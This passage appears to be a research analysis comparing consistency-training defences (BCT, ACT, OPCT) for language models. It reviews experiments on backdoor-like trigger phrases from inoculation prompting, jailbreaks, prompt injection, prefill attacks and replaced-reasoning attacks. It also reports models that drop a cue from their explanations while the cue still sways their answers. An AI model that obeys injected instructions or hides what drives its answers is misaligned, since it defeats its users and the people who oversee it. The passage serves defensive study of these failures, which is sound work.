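The best evidence that output-level training can have a broad effect comes from an experiment on trigger phrases. Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. To limit this, developers can use inoculation prompting, which puts a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) before every example during the harmful fine-tuning. The prompt describes the model as one that gives risky sports advice but is otherwise harmless. The model then learns to misbehave mainly when the prompt is present, so the prompt becomes a trigger phrase.

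Gautam and colleagues prepared three models in this way, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. A judge model rated 28.9–40.4% of their replies to general questions as misaligned when the phrase was present, and almost none when it was absent. The researchers then collected about 200 of each model's replies without the phrase and used BCT to train the model, in a single pass, to give the same replies with the phrase. This cut misaligned replies by 96–100%. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead eliminated only some of the misaligned replies.

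The effect also extended to phrases that were not in the BCT data. Gautam and Shah tested 17 other system prompts in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*. Some paraphrased the trigger, some hinted at it through a persona, and others were generic invitations to misbehave. On the sports dataset, every paraphrase and indirect version produced at most 3% misaligned replies. In similar experiments with bad medical advice and risky financial advice, all prompts but one produced at most 4% and 2%, respectively.

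The exception was a generic prompt that calls the model a malicious, evil assistant, which still produced rates of roughly 11–17%. The same three models averaged 60.1% on that prompt before any of this fine-tuning, so the remaining rate doesn't look like a sign of a narrow fix.

So BCT clearly changed how the models respond to more than one phrase. But these are paraphrases of the *cue*, not of the question, and the models could have passed by giving less weight to system prompts in general. A reader of the post by Gautam and Shah raised this worry, and was told in reply that the model might indeed ignore instructions about giving harmful advice. It would help to check whether the trained models still follow harmless system prompts, such as a request to answer in French.

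The paraphrases also had something in common before BCT. Several of them already set off the misbehaviour, although the models had never seen them during the harmful fine-tuning. The models therefore already treated these phrases like the trigger in at least this respect, and BCT may only have disabled whatever they all activate. That would be a broad change in behaviour without any new merging. (The inoculated models also behaved fairly well on many of the 17 prompts to begin with, so BCT can't take credit for every low rate.)

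### Cases where the change did not carry over

Gautam and colleagues also tested the Gemma-3-27B copy they had trained with BCT to stay calm when a user keeps rejecting its answers. The prompts contained facts about a historical villain, and a judge scored how well the copy's values held up, from 0 to 100. BCT raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when the same facts came after. Ordinary instruction tuning lowered the second score to 67.8, so about a third of that fall may have nothing to do with consistency training. Still, if the change from BCT depended only on what the prompt means, it should not reverse when the facts move.

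*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* tested BCT on new kinds of cue. The training prompts all contained an argument for a wrong answer, and the test prompts included five other cues. In Llama-3.1-8B, the new cues changed fewer answers on average after training. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, did not improve significantly, mainly because BCT made it more likely to follow the one cue that spans several turns of conversation.

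When a cue still moved the answer to the suggested option, both models' explanations mentioned the cue much less often after BCT. The model must still carry information about a cue that changes its answer, so in these cases training seems to have removed the cue from the explanations more thoroughly than from the computation.

Chance could produce some of this drop. The experiment drew one reply per prompt, so some answers would have switched even if the cue had no influence, and replies would be less likely to mention a cue that did not affect them. As training removes the cue's influence, these chance switches make up a larger share of the remaining switches. But the same work tested rate matching, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the model only for choosing the suggested answer as often with the cue as without it. For Llama on the new cues, rate matching reduced switching about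 as much as BCT did, with no significant drop in mentions, so chance probably does not explain the whole drop under BCT.

### Is the output target at fault, or the fixed data?

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue that BCT makes models memorise the surface forms of their training data. They attribute this to training on fixed target replies rather than on replies the model itself writes to the wrapped prompt.

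Their alternative, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), works as follows:

1. The model in training writes its own reply to the wrapped prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt and calculates how probable it finds each token of that reply.
3. Training lowers the probability of tokens that the first model finds likelier than the frozen copy does, and raises it for the opposite kind.
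4. The next step uses new replies from the updated model.

For a token *y*ₜ, the penalty is

δₜ = log *p*(*y*ₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − log *p*₀(*y*ₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens),

where *p* is the model in training and *p*₀ is the frozen copy. No hidden state appears in the formula, so this is still output-level training.

The table compares the two methods. The new attacks came from an attacker model trained separately against each copy, and a request counts as broken if any of 40 attempts succeeded.

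| Measure | Model | Untrained | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias rate | Qwen3-8B | 10.3% | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| Bias rate | Nemotron-30B | 13.3% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Bias rate | GPT-OSS-20B | 5.6% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Requests broken by new attacks | Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Requests broken by new attacks | Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Requests broken by new attacks | GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

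The BCT figures for new attacks are uncertain. They average 9.6% in the table, but Han and colleagues give an average of 5% in their main text and imply 13% in their abstract. BCT does worse than OPCT on all three figures.

BCT's perfect score on GPT-OSS-20B is not a success either, because that copy's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, while the OPCT copy still scored 88.4%. The damage doesn't seem inherent to BCT, since Shah and colleagues mixed in harmless prompts when they trained the same model with BCT, and its MMLU score fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Han and colleagues trained it for nine passes over about 100 harmful requests with one fixed reply each, which is likely to cause overfitting.

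They infer memorisation from these weaker results and do not test for it directly. Pure memorisation can't be the explanation, because after BCT, familiar attacks succeeded only 0–4.1% of the time on requests that were not in the training set. "Surface form" would therefore have to mean the style of the attack rather than particular texts.

One of Han and colleagues' sample replies does look like a shallow fix. Asked which factor raises the risk of lung cancer, the BCT copy of Qwen3-8B recalled the relevant trial and identified the right answer. It then chose a wrong answer because the prompt attributed it to an expert, so the cue was still affecting the decision late in the reasoning. However, this is a single example that they selected.

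OPCT shows that training on outputs need not produce a narrow result, though training on fixed data plausibly could. BCT trains the model to predict each token of a *clean* reply from the tokens before it. If the model's actual reply begins by discussing the user's opinion, the model is in a situation that training never covered. OPCT trains on the model's actual replies, including ones that begin this way.

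But OPCT also uses several new replies at each step where BCT uses one, compares probabilities instead of copying a single text, and uses a different learning rate and number of passes. A useful control would be to train a copy of the model with BCT on clean replies sampled anew throughout training. If it did as well as OPCT, the variety of the replies would matter more than their source.

Rate matching fits the same pattern, since it also trains on the model's own replies and reduced GPT-OSS-20B's switching on new cues. Neither study measured hidden states, so a model trained on its own replies might come to represent wrapped and clean prompts the same way, or it might just learn a correction that works in more situations.

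### Known and new attacks on five reasoning models

Shah and colleagues compared BCT and ACT on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They tested the models with rewritten harmful requests, most of which also add a pretext. The table shows how often these requests got a harmful answer, first with fixed attacks and then with an attacker trained against each copy.

| Model | Known attacks, ACT | Known attacks, BCT | New attacks, ACT | New attacks, BCT |
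|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.5% | 0.0% | 1% | 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.2% | 14.3% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 18.4% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4% | 51.0% | 14% | 36% |

For the two Qwen models, the BCT copies were already weaker against known attacks, so the copies are not matched and the first three rows are better comparisons. GPT-OSS-20B shows no difference on new attacks. For Phi-4-reasoning, most of the gap comes from 15 requests the attacker had practised on. On the other 85, the rates were 0% and 6%. The gap for Gemma-4-E4B is large and remains on requests the attacker had not practised on, where the rates were 30% and 58%.

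The trained attacker's results aren't an upper limit on how well an attack could do. Against the BCT copy of Qwen3-1.7B, it did worse than the fixed attacks (36% versus 51%), even though it had many attempts at each request.

Shah and colleagues also tested prompt injection, a wrapped-prompt problem in which someone plants instructions in text that the model is only supposed to process. This test gives the clearest matched result. Known injections succeeded at most 4% of the time against Qwen3-8B, whether it was trained with ACT or BCT. New injections succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 59.3% of examples with ACT and 94.4% with BCT. The smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern, with rates of 63.0% and 80.6%.

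The other three models are less clear:

- GPT-OSS-20B reversed its order. BCT was better against known injections, but new ones succeeded on 57.4% of examples with BCT and 37.0% with ACT. However, the ACT copy also completed the user's real task less often under attack.
- On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT was slightly better against new injections (42.6% against 49.5%), but its accuracy on ordinary classification tasks collapsed from 69.6% to 6.7%.
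- On Gemma-4-E4B, neither defence held.

ACT's advantage on new attacks fits the idea that bringing hidden states together covers more wordings than copying replies does, but it could also reflect a stronger intervention. In the jailbreak experiments, ACT lowered the five models' MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, while BCT lowered them by only 0.4 to 2.4. MMLU is a poor measure of whether a model now refuses too many harmless requests.

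BCT's fixed replies may also explain its weakness. When Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with OPCT, a similar attacker succeeded on 1.2% of requests, compared with 0% for ACT. They used a different judge and a higher threshold for counting a success, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But an output-level method seems able to get close to ACT's result, so robustness to new attacks is poor evidence about hidden states.

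### Replacing the model's reasoning

Shah and colleagues also tested whether the decision to refuse depends on the reasoning the model writes. They took jailbreaks that had worked on the untrained model and saved its reasoning, which concluded that it should comply. They then gave the trained copies the same prompts with this reasoning already filled in and let them write only the answer. The ACT copies of all five models refused at least 98% of the time, while the BCT copies of most models complied.

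They also tried two harder versions on the ACT copy of Qwen3-8B. In the first, the copy could continue the compliant reasoning. It did so for an average of 342 tokens before changing course, and it refused 95% of the time. In the second, it was given the first sentence of a compliant answer as well as the reasoning, and it still refused all 82 requests. They counted refusals in the main test with a simple heuristic, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

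Shah and colleagues infer that ACT trains the model to decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. The ACT loss applies to the last tokens of the prompt. Replacing the reasoning that follows can't change the hidden states at those tokens, and the model can still use them when it answers. The steering direction that the researchers extracted from these tokens is consistent with this inference. BCT, by contrast, trains the model on refusals that always follow safe reasoning, so the model may learn to refuse because its reasoning was safe.

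The test doesn't rule out other explanations for ACT. Its adapters stay active while the model reads the reasoning and writes the answer, so the copy may be recognising the harmful content again then. The copy reasons compliantly for 342 tokens before it changes course, which fits this explanation at least as well as a decision made in advance. The ACT copy may also have become more inclined to refuse in general. To test for an early decision, an experimenter could replace only the hidden states of the closing tokens with those from the untrained model. If the copy still refuses, the decision isn't stored only in those states.

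BCT's failure also does not show that the copy represents the wordings differently. Suppose BCT had merged the representations of a rewritten request and the blunt original at every closing token. The copy would then start to reason in the same way about both and would refuse both. It could still comply once someone replaced that reasoning, because it follows whatever reasoning precedes its answer.

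Results on prefill attacks support this reading because the advantage reversed. In tests by Gautam and colleagues, BCT stopped these attacks completely, whereas ACT left Llama-3.1-8B about as vulnerable as before and raised the extra compliance of Gemma-3-27B from 36% to 80%. Each method seems to do best when its loss acts on the tokens that matter for the attack, which is separate from whether two prompts converge.

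The replaced-reasoning test would be more useful with a control in which the experimenter also puts the same compliant reasoning after the blunt request, using the same BCT copy. If the copy complies with both versions, it is following the reasoning, and the test doesn't show whether the two prompts have merged. If it refuses the blunt request but complies with the rewritten one, the two prompts still differ somewhere inside the model in a way that affects the answer.
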